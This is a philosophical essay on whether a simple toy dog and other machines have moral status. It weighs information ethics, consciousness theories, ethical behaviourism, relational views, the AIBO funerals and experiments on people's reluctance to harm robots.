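In *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, Siponen (2005) criticizes a principle from Floridi's earlier papers, that every informational entity has a right to persist and to develop in a way that suits its nature. Siponen argues that this would seem to make it wrong to fish, or to kill cockroaches that might be spreading SARS in Hong Kong. Removing a computer virus would seem wrong too, since a virus is an informational entity whose nature is to spread. He grants that the theory could still recommend destroying the virus as the lesser evil, but under this principle doing so would remain blameworthy. He also doubts that ordinary people connect entropy with wrongdoing, whereas they can readily ask, "What if other people treated me that way?"

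In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi discusses a harsher version of the charge, that his theory asks people to protect a vat of toxic waste as carefully as a human being. If so, the theory would give little guidance at best and wrong guidance at worst.

He replies that critics overlook the words "minimal" and "overridable". All things can have worth without having equal worth, just as all physical objects have a size but not the same size. People who value every form of life can still approve of culling. He argues that things deserve more respect if they contribute more to the flourishing of the whole, and that people must destroy a dangerous biological virus for the sake of everything else. Weighing such things takes practical wisdom, he says, "not a pocket calculator". He compares the complaint that the theory is too abstract to use to complaining that a textbook on Newtonian physics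 doesn't explain how to fix a car.

This answers the objection that the theory gives wrong guidance, but the objection that it gives little guidance is harder to answer. Suppose the toy company has ten thousand unsold dogs that still have the barking loop. It can crush them, pay to change one entry in each table and give them away, or crush them and spend the repair money on a playground. Floridi's theory favours repair over crushing when nothing else is at stake. Once the playground is an option, the theory implies that the dogs count for something and that other things may count for more, but it doesn't specify how much more. The comparison with physics doesn't help here, because an engineer can use Newton's laws to calculate how far a car will travel before it stops, while nobody can use minimal worth to calculate how many toys a playground is worth.

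The theory does have one practical consequence, which is that destroying something always calls for some reason. The bored grandson didn't have one.

### The toy dog in a pyramid of moral status

In *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, Scheessele (2018) arranges several of these ideas in a four-level pyramid. A thing belongs at the highest level whose threshold it meets.

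| Degree of moral status | Threshold | Does the toy dog meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Moral agency | No |
| Significant to full | Sentience, as the capacity for pleasure and pain | Very unlikely |
| Minimal to significant | A good of its own | Yes, if ends chosen by a designer are enough |
| Negligible to minimal | None beyond existing, on Floridi's view | Yes |

Scheessele puts current intelligent machines at the same level of moral status as an oak tree, the third from the top. One of his examples is a small robot that researchers ordered to walk off a table. They had programmed it to check whether an order would cause it needless damage, and it refused until one of them coaxed it into his arms. Scheessele thinks staying intact was one of the robot's ends. The toy dog has no such end. If it became excited near the edge of a table, it would bark and turn in a circle even if that made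 it fall off. But its parts serve other ends, and Scheessele allows that some machines without intelligence may have a good of their own, so on a generous reading the toy dog belongs at the same level as the oak.

Scheessele proposes that people have meaningful obligations only to intelligent machines with "functional morality", a term that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use for machines built to behave as if they had moral duties. The toy dog has neither intelligence nor functional morality, so on this view people would have no meaningful obligations to it, even if it had some moral standing.

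The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the pyramid. Scheessele assumes that people can have obligations to trees, since he uses those obligations as the upper limit on what people owe machines. But an oak doesn't behave as if it had duties, so he has to explain why a machine at the same level must do so to be owed anything. Without that explanation, either people owe the toy dog a little or they owe the oak nothing.

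### What it might be like to be a thermostat

Other philosophers accept that moral status depends on experience but suspect that even very simple machines have experiences. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers asks what it might be like to be a thermostat. He considers progressively simpler animals and devices and finds no obvious point at which experience should disappear. He adds a speculative principle that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. His thermostat has three states, which make it heat, cool or do nothing. He suggests that if it has experiences, it has three, a little like seeing only black, white or grey, though they would probably be even simpler than that.

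The toy dog also has three states, so it might have experiences about as simple. But there may be a stopping point even if it isn't obvious, just as some men are bald even though no single hair separates them from men who aren't. Chalmers also recognises that his reasoning may imply that almost everything has experiences, since even a rock that expands and contracts carries information. The kettle would then be as likely to have experiences as the dog.

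Even if Chalmers is right, the dog would not enjoy or suffer from experiences like shades of grey. It would be like Basl's colour mind, which has no attitude towards what it sees.

### Loops in the hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason to take simple machines seriously. It holds that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. Φ (phi) measures this by how much cutting the influence of some parts on the others would change what the system's present state implies about its past and future. The cut used is the one that makes the least difference. In a chain of parts where each affects only the next, no influence runs backwards, so cutting in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero, which means that, according to the theory, a system needs feedback to be conscious at all.

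The feedback has to be in the hardware. Suppose one factory builds the toy dog's nine entries directly into a circuit, and another runs the same nine entries as a program on an ordinary chip. The functions δ and λ are identical, so the toys behave the same way, but under the theory they could have different values of Φ. Tononi and his colleagues hold that a conventional computer would have next to no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain, because its circuits don't form one integrated whole. But Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) call a light detector with only two parts minimally conscious, because each part affects the other.

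This theory is incompatible with the computational functionalism that Butlin and colleagues assumed for their checklist. The dog's inability to learn is also irrelevant under this theory, because a loop with fixed wiring can have a positive Φ. A common kind of electronic memory cell consists of two components, each feeding its output to the other, so the theory might imply that the cell recording whether the dog is excited has a tiny amount of experience. But the same cell could be used in a pocket calculator, so any experience it had would have nothing to do with dogs, whimpers or kicks.

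The theory is also highly contested. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Aaronson took this to refute the theory, while Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. A more basic limitation is that even if the toy dog had a positive Φ, this wouldn't show whether its experience was pleasant or unpleasant.

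### A small chance and ten million toys

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues in an essay on video-game characters that they differ from animals only in degree, so people who care a lot about animals should care at least a tiny bit about the more elaborate characters. He makes a similar case for programs that learn from rewards and punishments. If sentience comes in degrees, he argues, such programs may have a very small degree of it. If it is all or nothing, we should still allow some chance that they have it. Either way, each program has only a tiny moral weight, but there can be a great many of them.

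The toy dog is much simpler than Tomasik's main examples, but the same reasoning can be tried on it. The following numbers are invented to show how the sum works, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose that:

- a company sells ten million toy dogs;
- the chance that such a toy feels anything is one in a million;
- a child handles each toy for six hours over its lifetime;
- if the toy feels anything, being handled is one hundredth as bad for it as a trodden paw is for a real dog.

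The expected harm, measured in hours of a real dog's pain, is then:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 6 × 1/100 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes.

Since the toys are identical, probably either all of them feel something or none do. The 36 minutes therefore represents a tiny chance of a great deal of pain and a very large chance of none. The result also depends heavily on the second number.

| Chance that the toy feels anything | Expected harm |
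|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 600 hours |
| One in a million | 36 minutes |
| One in a trillion | About 0.002 seconds |

No evidence is precise enough to show which of these rows is right. The same calculation applies to thermostats and pocket calculators, so anyone who worries about toy dogs on this basis has the same reason to worry about many other devices.

### Not knowing what would be bad for it

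The sum assumes that being handled is bad for the toy. But as Basl points out, nobody knows what a machine would like or dislike if it had any attitudes.

His point changes the expected harm to 36 minutes × (*b* − *g*), where *b* is the chance that being handled feels bad to the toy, if it feels anything, and *g* is the chance that it feels equally good. If we have no reason to favour either, *b* and *g* are both one half and the expected harm is zero. Even a small difference would matter: if *b* were 51% and *g* were 49%, the expected harm would be about 43 seconds. But the toy dog gives us no reason to think either feeling more likely, because its designer chose the whimper and nothing in its table works to end one state or prolong another.

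Basl distinguishes what is permissible from what is excusable, rather than arguing in terms of chances. Suppose people ought always to do whatever has the best results. A woman buys a car after careful thought. While driving it on a trip to Washington, she accidentally kills the President, who has run into the street, and a series of wars follows. By that standard she was wrong to buy the car, but nobody should blame her for it. Basl thinks people likewise have an excuse for violating obligations to machines if they couldn't have known about those obligations.

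If the toys did suffer, this excuse would clear their owners of blame, but the suffering would be just as bad, so this form of the argument doesn't answer Tomasik's concern. Basl mentions a stronger version in a note, for readers who think that obligations depend on what people can know. In that version, nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do, and nobody can serve interests they can't identify, so people would have no obligation to take the interests of current machines into account.

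That answer works for an owner deciding whether to stroke the dog or leave it in a cupboard, because nothing favours either choice. It works less well for someone asking whether the company should make the toys at all, since one can avoid creating a being without knowing what it would like. The possible good and bad still cancel out if suffering and pleasure count equally, but if suffering counts twice as much as equal pleasure, the expected harm is 18 minutes. The same ten million toys would give children sixty million hours of play. Even if the chance that the toys can feel were one in a thousand, the harm would come to 300 hours, which is too little to justify closing the factory.

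The excuse argument therefore lets people set the sum aside for now, but does not show that it is wrong. Basl also treats the excuse as temporary. He says people should treat current machines as mere machines "until the day" they can tell whether the machines are conscious, or have both good reason to think they may be creating artificial consciousness and some idea of its attitudes. Examining the toy dog more closely is unlikely to bring that day, because anyone can already read its whole table. People would need a well-supported theory of which physical states feel bad. Nobody is at fault for this ignorance, which matters because the woman's excuse depended on her having thought the purchase through as well as she could.

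The argument is weaker for the learning programs that concern Tomasik. Such a program has a reward signal that shapes its later behavior, and this at least suggests which outcomes might be good or bad for it. A company that built one would find it harder to claim that it knew nothing about which outcomes those might be.

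## Standing based on behaviour or on human relationships

In the theories discussed so far, the toy dog's moral status depends on whether it has internal features such as ends, information or experience. In ethical behaviourism, a machine's status depends on what it does, and in the relational view, on its place in people's lives. Both views appeal to people who doubt that anyone will ever settle what, if anything, a machine feels.

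### Danaher's argument from behaviour

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), argues for ethical behaviourism in three steps.

1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, they should grant the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. So it can be right to grant robots significant moral status.

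"Significant" means that nobody may harm the being without a strong moral reason. Danaher says "roughly" because no two beings behave exactly alike. Two people can have different careers, habits and beliefs and still have the same moral status. A robot has to show most of the relevant behaviour consistently in similar circumstances. If it behaved like a certain animal, people would owe it what they owe that animal, which might include not damaging it, erasing its memory or switching it off without good reason.

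Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Danaher accepts that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being moral status, and he doesn't reduce pain to wincing and crying out. But nobody can observe another being's sentience, so people infer it from behaviour, and he thinks behaviour that justifies the inference for a dog should also justify it for a robot. Anyone who finds the robot's behaviour unconvincing has to reconsider relying on the same behaviour in the dog.

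Danaher applies this even to philosophers' "zombies", imagined beings that look and act exactly like people but have no experiences. He thinks people should treat a zombie like anyone else, because its behaviour would always outweigh any evidence they could have that it lacked experiences.

### What he says about Sophia

Danaher introduces the argument with Sophia, a robot made by Hanson Robotics that can raise its eyebrows, smile and smirk. Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship at a conference in Riyadh in October 2017. Bryson called this insulting because the Saudi government didn't recognise the full rights of many people, particularly women and migrant workers. Sarah Porter, founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk.

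Porter's joke suggests that no performance could be enough for moral status. Danaher disagrees, but he doesn't claim that Sophia's performance was enough. He says the robot's conversation and movement were limited, and that his paper is about how to decide such questions and takes no position on any existing robot. He also separates moral status from citizenship. People can think it wrong to hurt a horse without letting it vote, and even people who thought Sophia had significant moral status wouldn't have to make it a citizen.

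### Two minutes with the toy dog

The toy dog is much easier to test than Sophia because it has only nine responses. A tester can see them all in less than two minutes by starting with the dog asleep, then clapping, waiting thirty seconds, patting it twice, clapping, patting, clapping and waiting another minute. The dog stays silent at the first clap, then snores, yawns, wags its tail, barks and turns in a circle, whimpers, barks, sits and lies down.

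The toy has a small repertoire, and its behaviour is also inconsistent with pain. It whimpered when the grandson kicked it because it had just barked at a slammed door and was in its excited state. After thirty quiet seconds it would have been in its calm state, and the same kick would have made it wag its tail. If he had kicked it while it was asleep, it would have yawned.

In Danaher's example of faking, a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. The next day you see him running down the street and jumping on the spot a hundred times, and you learn that he told nobody else about the pain. His behaviour alone now gives you good reason to think he was pretending. The toy dog's tail wagging after a hard kick is the same sort of evidence. The toy clearly fails the comparison with a real dog, which would cower, limp or keep away from the boy.

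Failing Danaher's test doesn't prove that the toy dog has no moral status, because he presents the test only as a sufficient condition. A real dog under a general anaesthetic would fail it too. But he rejects theories on which something can be sentient without showing any outward sign of it, since nobody could apply them. An ethical behaviourist therefore has no reason to grant moral status to the toy, and can reach this conclusion without a theory of consciousness.

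### Trying a simpler animal

The toy might do better if compared with an animal with simpler behaviour. Danaher sees problems with setting the behavioural threshold for moral status either high or low. A high threshold, such as behaving like a competent adult, would reassure sceptics and guard against anthropomorphism. But many philosophers think that, when in doubt, it is worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. This favours a low threshold, and Danaher gives chickens and mice as examples of animals that people already protect despite their limited behaviour. (He also makes a comparison with people who have severe disabilities, but says the argument can rest on animals alone.) He suggests that robots might soon match such animals, or might already, but says only detailed study could show this.

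The toy dog's behaviour falls far short of a mouse's. A mouse searches for food, hides when startled and learns which places to avoid, and the toy never does any of these things.

The toy might match a mussel, which closes its shell when disturbed and opens it again later. Over a few minutes, the toy's behaviour is at least as varied. But Danaher's first premise covers only beings that people widely agree have significant moral status, and there is no such agreement about mussels or other animals simple enough for the toy to match.

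Suppose someone thinks that mussels have moral status. Under Danaher's principle, she must either grant the toy dog the same status or stop treating a closing shell as the reason for granting it to mussels. The second seems more reasonable. She probably cares about mussels because they are living animals with nerve cells and a distant ancestry in common with animals that feel pain. Danaher allows, for the sake of argument, that an animal might need to show less behaviour because it is biological. If the toy matched a mussel's behaviour, she would therefore learn that the behaviour was too simple to be good evidence, and would learn little about the toy.

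The mussel also shows a gap in the test. Danaher deliberately leaves the content of the standard open, and he doesn't specify which behaviour to compare or how long to watch. A yawning toy dog could pass for a sleepy puppy in a ten-second video. His requirement that people test for equivalence properly and not jump to conclusions is enough to exclude the toy dog, but it helps less with a machine like Paro, whose behaviour changes as people handle it.

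Danaher cites the low threshold as an objection to Bryson's advice to build only robots that lack moral status. He thinks following this advice might require robots with no outward sign of intention, desire or agency, which would nearly ban robots altogether. He seems to overstate the difficulty. The toy dog's designer gave it signs of fear and pleasure, and people respond to them, but its behaviour still falls far short of a mouse's.

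### Evidence, design and spare parts

The most likely objection to ethical behaviourism is that behaviour is only evidence of a mind, and that a programmed whimper is very poor evidence. Danaher accepts that behaviour is only evidence, but replies that people have nothing better, since even brain scans can only be interpreted with the help of behaviour. Neuroscientists learn that a pattern of brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner how they feel.

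Danaher also counts the workings of the brain as "behaviour", since researchers can observe and record them. If brain activity counts, the table that controls the toy dog presumably does too, so a critic who opens the toy and reads the table's nine entries is using evidence that Danaher permits. Reading the table is also more reliable than patting the dog, because a tester who only patted the version with a hidden counter could give up after ninety strokes and never learn that it changes at the hundredth. This broad meaning of "behaviour" makes the theory more sensible, but it also makes it harder to see what remains of Danaher's claim that what goes on inside doesn't matter.

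Another objection concerns the machine's history. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that if a robot behaves a certain way because someone designed and programmed it to, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher answers that people also design animals, through selective breeding, and may one day design children through genetic engineering. Nobody would deny such a child moral status because of what her parents chose. He adds that evolution is also a kind of design process.

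This reply refutes the claim that nothing designed can have moral status, but Hauskeller's point was about what explains the behaviour. Parents who chose their daughter's genes would not have chosen her individual cries, so when she cries after a fall, pain still explains the crying. The toy dog's designer chose the whimper itself, so the toy's design history weakens the evidence that it feels pain in a way that the girl's does not.

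Danaher is more convincing about materials and replaceable parts. He imagines someone who learns that her loving husband of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. It would be cruel of her to decide that he no longer mattered. Nor is it acceptable to deafen someone just because doctors can fit a cochlear implant. If the toy dog did have moral status, it wouldn't lose that status because its body is plastic or because the shop sells identical dogs.

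### Status that comes from relationships

Danaher thinks that moral status depends on a property such as sentience, and that behaviour is the way to detect it. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, reject the search for such a property. Gunkel gives two reasons in *The Rights of Machines*. Philosophers have never agreed on which property matters, and have favoured reason, speech, consciousness and the capacity to suffer at different times. Most of these properties are also inner states that nobody can observe in anyone else.

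Coeckelbergh says that people deal with a thing before they know what it is, and give it moral status in the course of those dealings. This reverses the usual account, in which they first find out what it is and then work out how to treat it. Gunkel connects this with the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when another being confronts us and demands a response. Levinas says such a being has a "face". For Gunkel, who belongs to the moral community is a matter of "decision and not discovery".

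Danaher reports that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, in a paper about animals, single out a proper name and a place in the home as things that help to give an animal a face. A pig called Rosie that sleeps in the kitchen has a different standing from a numbered pig in a shed.

The child described earlier has stroked her toy dog every day for ten years without changing how it works. On every theory considered so far, her dog has the same moral status as a new one. On the relational view, it is relevant that she has named the dog, taken it on holiday and told her friends not to drop it, so it may have a status that a new one lacks.

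The relational view doesn't imply that every cherished toy has rights. Gunkel considers treating social robots as tools or extending moral standing to them, and finds neither option fully satisfactory. Danaher complains that the relational view gives no clear guidance about how to treat anything, but notes that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't intend it to.

### Funerals for robot dogs

*In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) describes funerals for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at a temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. Sony sold about 150,000 AIBOs before it ended production in 2006, and in 2014 it announced that it would stop supporting them. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, had founded a repair company, A-Fun, which could mend the dogs only with parts from other AIBOs. He came to think of those other AIBOs as organ donors. Out of respect for their owners' feelings,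 he asked the temple's head priest, Bungen Oi, to hold funerals before his staff took the donors apart.

The first service, in 2015, was for 17 robot dogs, and by April 2018 the total had reached about 800. Each dog wears a tag with its own name and its owner's. The priest chants and burns incense as he would for a person, but pliers lie in front of the dogs instead of the usual fruit. A-Fun's employees stand in for the families.

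*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), a study of these services by the anthropologists White and Katsuno, reports that many owners felt their AIBO had its own personality, spirit or heart. A-Fun's staff call repairs "surgery". In a letter quoted in The Jakarta Post (2018), one owner was relieved that someone would say a prayer for the dog.

The dogs' funerals illustrate Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's relational view well. The owners gave the dogs names and a place in the family, and the ceremony marks the end of that place. The Jakarta Post quotes Norimatsu as saying that he wants to return the souls to the owners and "make the robot a machine", and that his company never takes parts before the funeral. On the relational view, the ceremony could literally change the dog's moral status, because people gave the dog its standing and afterwards treat it as a source of spare parts.

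Owners could train AIBO to some extent, so it isn't a perfect example of a simple responsive machine. But the relational view doesn't depend on what the machine can do, and it would apply equally if a family held the same ceremony for a toy dog with nine rules.

However, not everyone involved describes the funerals as the relational view does. Oi said that AIBO has no feelings but "acts as a mirror for human emotions", which suggests that the ceremony is for the owners. He also said that "all things have a bit of soul". If so, the pliers have one too, and the dogs don't get theirs from their place in the family. White and Katsuno found that users playfully treated the robots as alive while keeping in mind that they weren't.

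If A-Fun took a dog apart without a funeral, the owner would clearly have grounds to complain, since the company had promised a ceremony and knew how much it meant. The artefact view can accept this as an indirect duty. The funerals show that people can give a machine a place in their moral lives while knowing what it is, but not that skipping one would wrong the dog as well as its owner.

### Popularity and cuteness

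If a thing's moral status comes from how people treat it, that status seems to depend on whether they happen to like it. A toy dog with large eyes would matter more than an ugly one, and a best-selling toy more than one that nobody bought. People might also lose their moral status when others stopped caring about them.

Gunkel expects the charge of relativism and, borrowing a tactic from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, accepts it, but he denies that relativism means anything goes. Following Robert Scott, he takes it to mean that people have to establish their standards together and keep renewing them. On this account, neither one child's affection nor a company's sales figures would settle a toy's status. People would have to defend to one another how they treat the toy, and be ready to change that treatment.

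He and Coeckelbergh also make the same charge against accounts that base moral status on properties. Societies that denied moral status to women and slaves often appealed to a list of supposedly necessary properties, drawn up by people who already had status. Someone has to choose what goes on such a list, even if it looks neutral. A follower of Levinas can answer the worry about cuteness by saying that the demand for a response comes from the other being, whether or not one finds it appealing. On this view, large eyes may explain why people notice one toy and ignore another, but an animal's ugliness doesn't excuse ignoring it.

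These answers make the relational view less arbitrary than it first appears, but they don't resolve the problem of communities that agree to exclude someone. Slaveholders also established standards together and renewed them. Unless the relational view includes some way to tell good responses from bad ones, its defenders can say only that other people now decide differently, not that the slaveholders were mistaken.

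### Köhler on moral status "on the cheap"

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, compares moral status with colour. On some theories, to be red is to look red to suitable observers in suitable conditions, so a tomato stays red in the dark. Likewise, a being could have moral status if it would draw moral concern from people who engaged with it honestly and without distorting misconceptions. The reactions of slaveholders who had hardened themselves would then not count. Köhler admits that this may not be exactly what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have in mind.

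He offers this help as part of an argument against both views. He calls a view "minimalist" if it gives a sufficient condition for granting moral status that people can apply without first settling any questions about minds. He argues that ethical behaviourism and the relational view are plausible only if one adds assumptions about which things have minds, so neither avoids those difficult questions.

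His case against Danaher begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. A person can receive only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a lifetime, so in principle someone could list them all with the right outputs, put the list on a chip and build a "Blockhead twin" that acts just like that person. The toy dog works in much the same way, with a table of nine entries. Nobody could build the twin in practice, because such tables grow too quickly. Even with the toy's three inputs, a table that allowed a different response to every possible run of twenty inputs would need 3²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 billion.

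Köhler thinks that if a boulder were about to crush either the person or the twin, one should obviously save the person. He thinks the best explanation is that the twin has no mind. Danaher can reply that the twin isn't equivalent to a person in his broad sense of "equivalent", since nothing on the chip works like a brain. But then his test picks out the same things as functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states.

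Köhler argues that this is no coincidence. Suppose everyone on Earth played the part of one neuron by telephoning others according to a list of instructions, and the whole network controlled a robot that behaved like a person. Someone who thinks this "Global Brain" has no mind will readily shut it down to save a human being, while a functionalist who thinks it has one will find the choice agonising. Their judgements about moral status follow their judgements about minds. On another theory, mental states require a history of natural selection, so Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has none despite his behaviour. Köhler thinks most people who believed this would deny him the moral status of a human being.

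The argument relies on reactions to strange cases, which a committed behaviourist can refuse to trust. Still, it identifies a real weakness in the claim that behaviour alone is enough for moral standing. The dispute does not affect the toy dog, which fails to qualify whether it is judged by its outward behaviour, its inner workings or its history.

Köhler makes a similar argument about relationships. People who meet Sophia may feel concern for it, but he says the concern disappears once they understand that it is little more than a "chat-bot with a face". Their ability to detect minds has not worked properly. To exclude such reactions, the relational view has to count only those that people have when this ability is working properly, and deciding when it is requires a view about which things have minds.

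The AIBO funerals seem to count against Köhler. A-Fun's staff understand the insides of these robot dogs as well as anyone, yet Norimatsu said he felt that they had souls. Understanding a machine evidently doesn't always end attachment to it. Köhler can answer with the example of his wedding ring, which he cares about far more than about an identical ring, but not for its own sake. He concedes that the relational view still needs a way to separate this kind of caring from moral concern. Oi's remark about the mirror suggests that the owners' attachment to their dogs is at least partly like Köhler's attachment to his ring.

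Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reject Köhler's condition and insist that the practice of caring for a thing is enough for moral status. The toy dog could then have moral status, but only in a different sense from the one the artefact view denies. Ten years of stroking have given the dog a history with the child but no interests. If her brother kicks it, she can rightly complain, and she can explain why an identical new dog wouldn't make up for it.

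## Whether cruelty to a simple machine harms people

Suppose the brother who kicked his sister's toy dog has an identical dog of his own. Every evening he claps to make it bark and then kicks it because he likes the whimper. He owns the toy and nobody else hears it, so it is hard to say who could complain, but many people would still want him to stop. One old argument explains why without giving the dog any moral status. It holds that being cruel to the toy could lead him to treat people badly later.

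### Kant's argument and its extension to robots

Immanuel Kant thought that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have moral status. He accepted that animals are sentient but denied that people owe them anything. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant said the man damages his own humanity, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

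Kate Darling (2021), in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, applies similar reasoning to social robots. Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, imagines her child kicking a robotic dog in the head in a park. She would step in partly because the robot belongs to someone else and partly because she wouldn't want her child to learn that it is fine to kick living things.

Tobias Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, states the argument as follows.

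1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot is one that looks and behaves like a being that feels. Treating it badly means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. The argument is about people who do this regularly, so it gives little basis for judging a single kick.

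Flattery takes the moral premise for granted, as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The premise about how people change is a claim of fact, and he defends it by describing how the change might happen. His account has three parts:

- people react to the machine as if it could feel, even when they know it can't;
- someone who regularly acts against this reaction weakens it;
- the same reaction helps to stop people from hurting one another, so weakening it makes them worse to other people.

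Darling's example of the child in the park doesn't quite fit this account. A small child who doesn't yet know what a kick does to a dog has no reaction to suppress, but could still learn the wrong lesson from a toy that keeps working after a kick. The brother is old enough to know what a kick does, so the argument applies to him only if all three parts are true.

### Whether people react as if the machine could feel

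Furby has a tilt sensor, and when someone turns it over it says "Me scared". Freedom Baird, who bought one in 1999 as a graduate student at MIT, found this so uncomfortable that she hurried to turn it upright. In 2011 the hosts of the podcast Radiolab tried a test she had suggested. As Darling describes it, they asked six children aged about seven or eight to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. The children put the hamster down after eight seconds on average and the Furby after about a minute. They held the doll for about five minutes, until their arms got tired.

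The children's explanations suggest that they pitied the Furby. One didn't want it to be scared, and another said that holding it upside down "made me feel like a coward". But a Furby held upside down complains out loud, and a child might turn it upright just to stop the noise. The hosts could have checked this with a toy that played an irritating tune when upside down. The test also involved only six children in a radio studio, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

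In 2006, Peter Kahn and colleagues observed eighty preschool children, each of whom played with the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children mistreated the stuffed dog more often, while they were more often wary of AIBO and more often tried to get it to respond to them. Wariness could explain their gentleness toward AIBO as well as pity could, since a child who isn't sure what a machine will do next has a reason not to hit it.

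Adults also react when a simple machine seems to suffer. In 2012 Darling and a colleague gave a workshop for about thirty people, who played in groups with five Pleos, toy dinosaurs that whimper when someone holds them up by the tail. The groups named their dinosaurs and dressed them up for a fashion show. After a break the organisers told everyone to punish the robots, and later to destroy them with a knife, a hammer or a hatchet. Everyone refused, and one woman took out her dinosaur's batteries, explaining a little sheepishly that she wanted to spare it the pain. A man struck his own group's Pleo with the hatchet only after the organisers threatened to destroy all five.

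Darling herself says the workshop wasn't science. People were giggling, they could all see one another, and nobody wanted to be the first to smash something the whole room had just applauded. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues reduced the social pressure by showing people videos of a toy dinosaur being tortured or treated normally. Viewers showed more physical arousal and reported more negative emotions during the torture video, and their reactions were related to their scores on an empathy test. Physical arousal is harder to fake than a polite answer, but a violent scene can upset even someone who feels no pity for its target.

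### A story about a plastic insect

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, used the Hexbug Nano, a small, cheap robot that scuttles about like an insect and, unlike Furby and Pleo, doesn't complain when people mistreat it. They asked 101 people to watch one and then hit it with a mallet, and timed how long each person hesitated.

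The Hexbug moved while people watched it in half of the conditions and lay still in the others. Some people read nothing about it before the experimenter gave them the mallet. Others read a few sentences describing it as "Frank", who is friendly and likes to play, or describing where "this object" had been in recent months. The two stories had similar effects, so the researchers combined their results.

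| | Moving Hexbug | Still Hexbug |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a story | 5.05 seconds | 6.45 seconds |
| People who read nothing | 4.44 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

People hesitated about two and a half times as long over a still Hexbug if they had read a story about it. This was the only difference in the table that was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Movement made no significant difference, possibly because the scuttling toy put off some people who dislike insects, while others found it more lifelike.

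People might hesitate because they think an object with a history is valuable, rather than because they pity it. Darling and colleagues therefore gave everyone a standard empathy questionnaire. Those in the upper half for "empathic concern", the tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, compared with 3.55 seconds for the lower half. Scores for getting absorbed in fiction, or for becoming distressed when others suffer, made no significant difference. This supports the idea that pity was at least partly the cause. The evidence would be stronger if people had filled in the questionnaire beforehand, because struggling to hit Frank may have led them to describe themselves as more compassionate than they otherwise would.

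The result suggests that a name on the toy dog's collar could affect how people treat it as much as its whimper does. Designers can choose the whimper but usually leave the name to the child.

### Twenty-five students with a hammer

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) had students destroy a very simple robot that crawled towards light. In one version, both light sensors worked at full sensitivity, so the robot could follow a torch. In the other, the researchers turned one sensor down to the minimum, and the robot wandered about.

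Each of the 25 students played with a robot for three minutes. The experimenter then said the robot had failed to evolve enough intelligence, handed the student a hammer, and told them to kill it before it could pass on its genes. Students given a robot that wandered hit it 9.6 times on average, while those given one that followed a light hit it 3.4 times. The researchers concluded that a robot's apparent intelligence affects how destructively people behave towards it.

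More blows may not mean less reluctance. The students had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving and its lights went out, so someone who tapped it reluctantly could need more blows than someone who smashed it at once. The averages for men and women give some reason to think this happened.

| Robot | Students | Average hits | Average pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandered about | 5 women | 11.6 | 4.0 |
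| Wandered about | 6 men | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Followed the light | 5 women | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Followed the light | 9 men | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The women with the wandering robot hit it most often but broke it into the fewest pieces, which looks more like reluctance than enthusiasm. Hesitation times might have settled this, but the researchers couldn't measure them because the camera failed to record sound. They call their results an indication rather than solid proof. The students' remarks are easier to interpret. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", and another said, "This is inhumane!"

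People can evidently feel bad about hurting a robot and still do it. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. About 65% of Milgram's volunteers went up to the highest voltage. When the target was a robot made of Lego, all twenty volunteers did, though they had shown some sympathy for it.

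This result doesn't refute the indirect argument. Flattery's account depends on people having the reaction and overriding it, as those twenty volunteers seem to have done. But the result suggests that people react less strongly to a robot than to a person, so overriding the reaction may also take less effort and change them less.

### Knowing that it is only a toy

The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that what people get used to depends on what they believe. Someone who kicks a robot believes that its yelp doesn't come from pain, so kicking it doesn't get them used to causing what they believe is pain, as kicking a real dog would.

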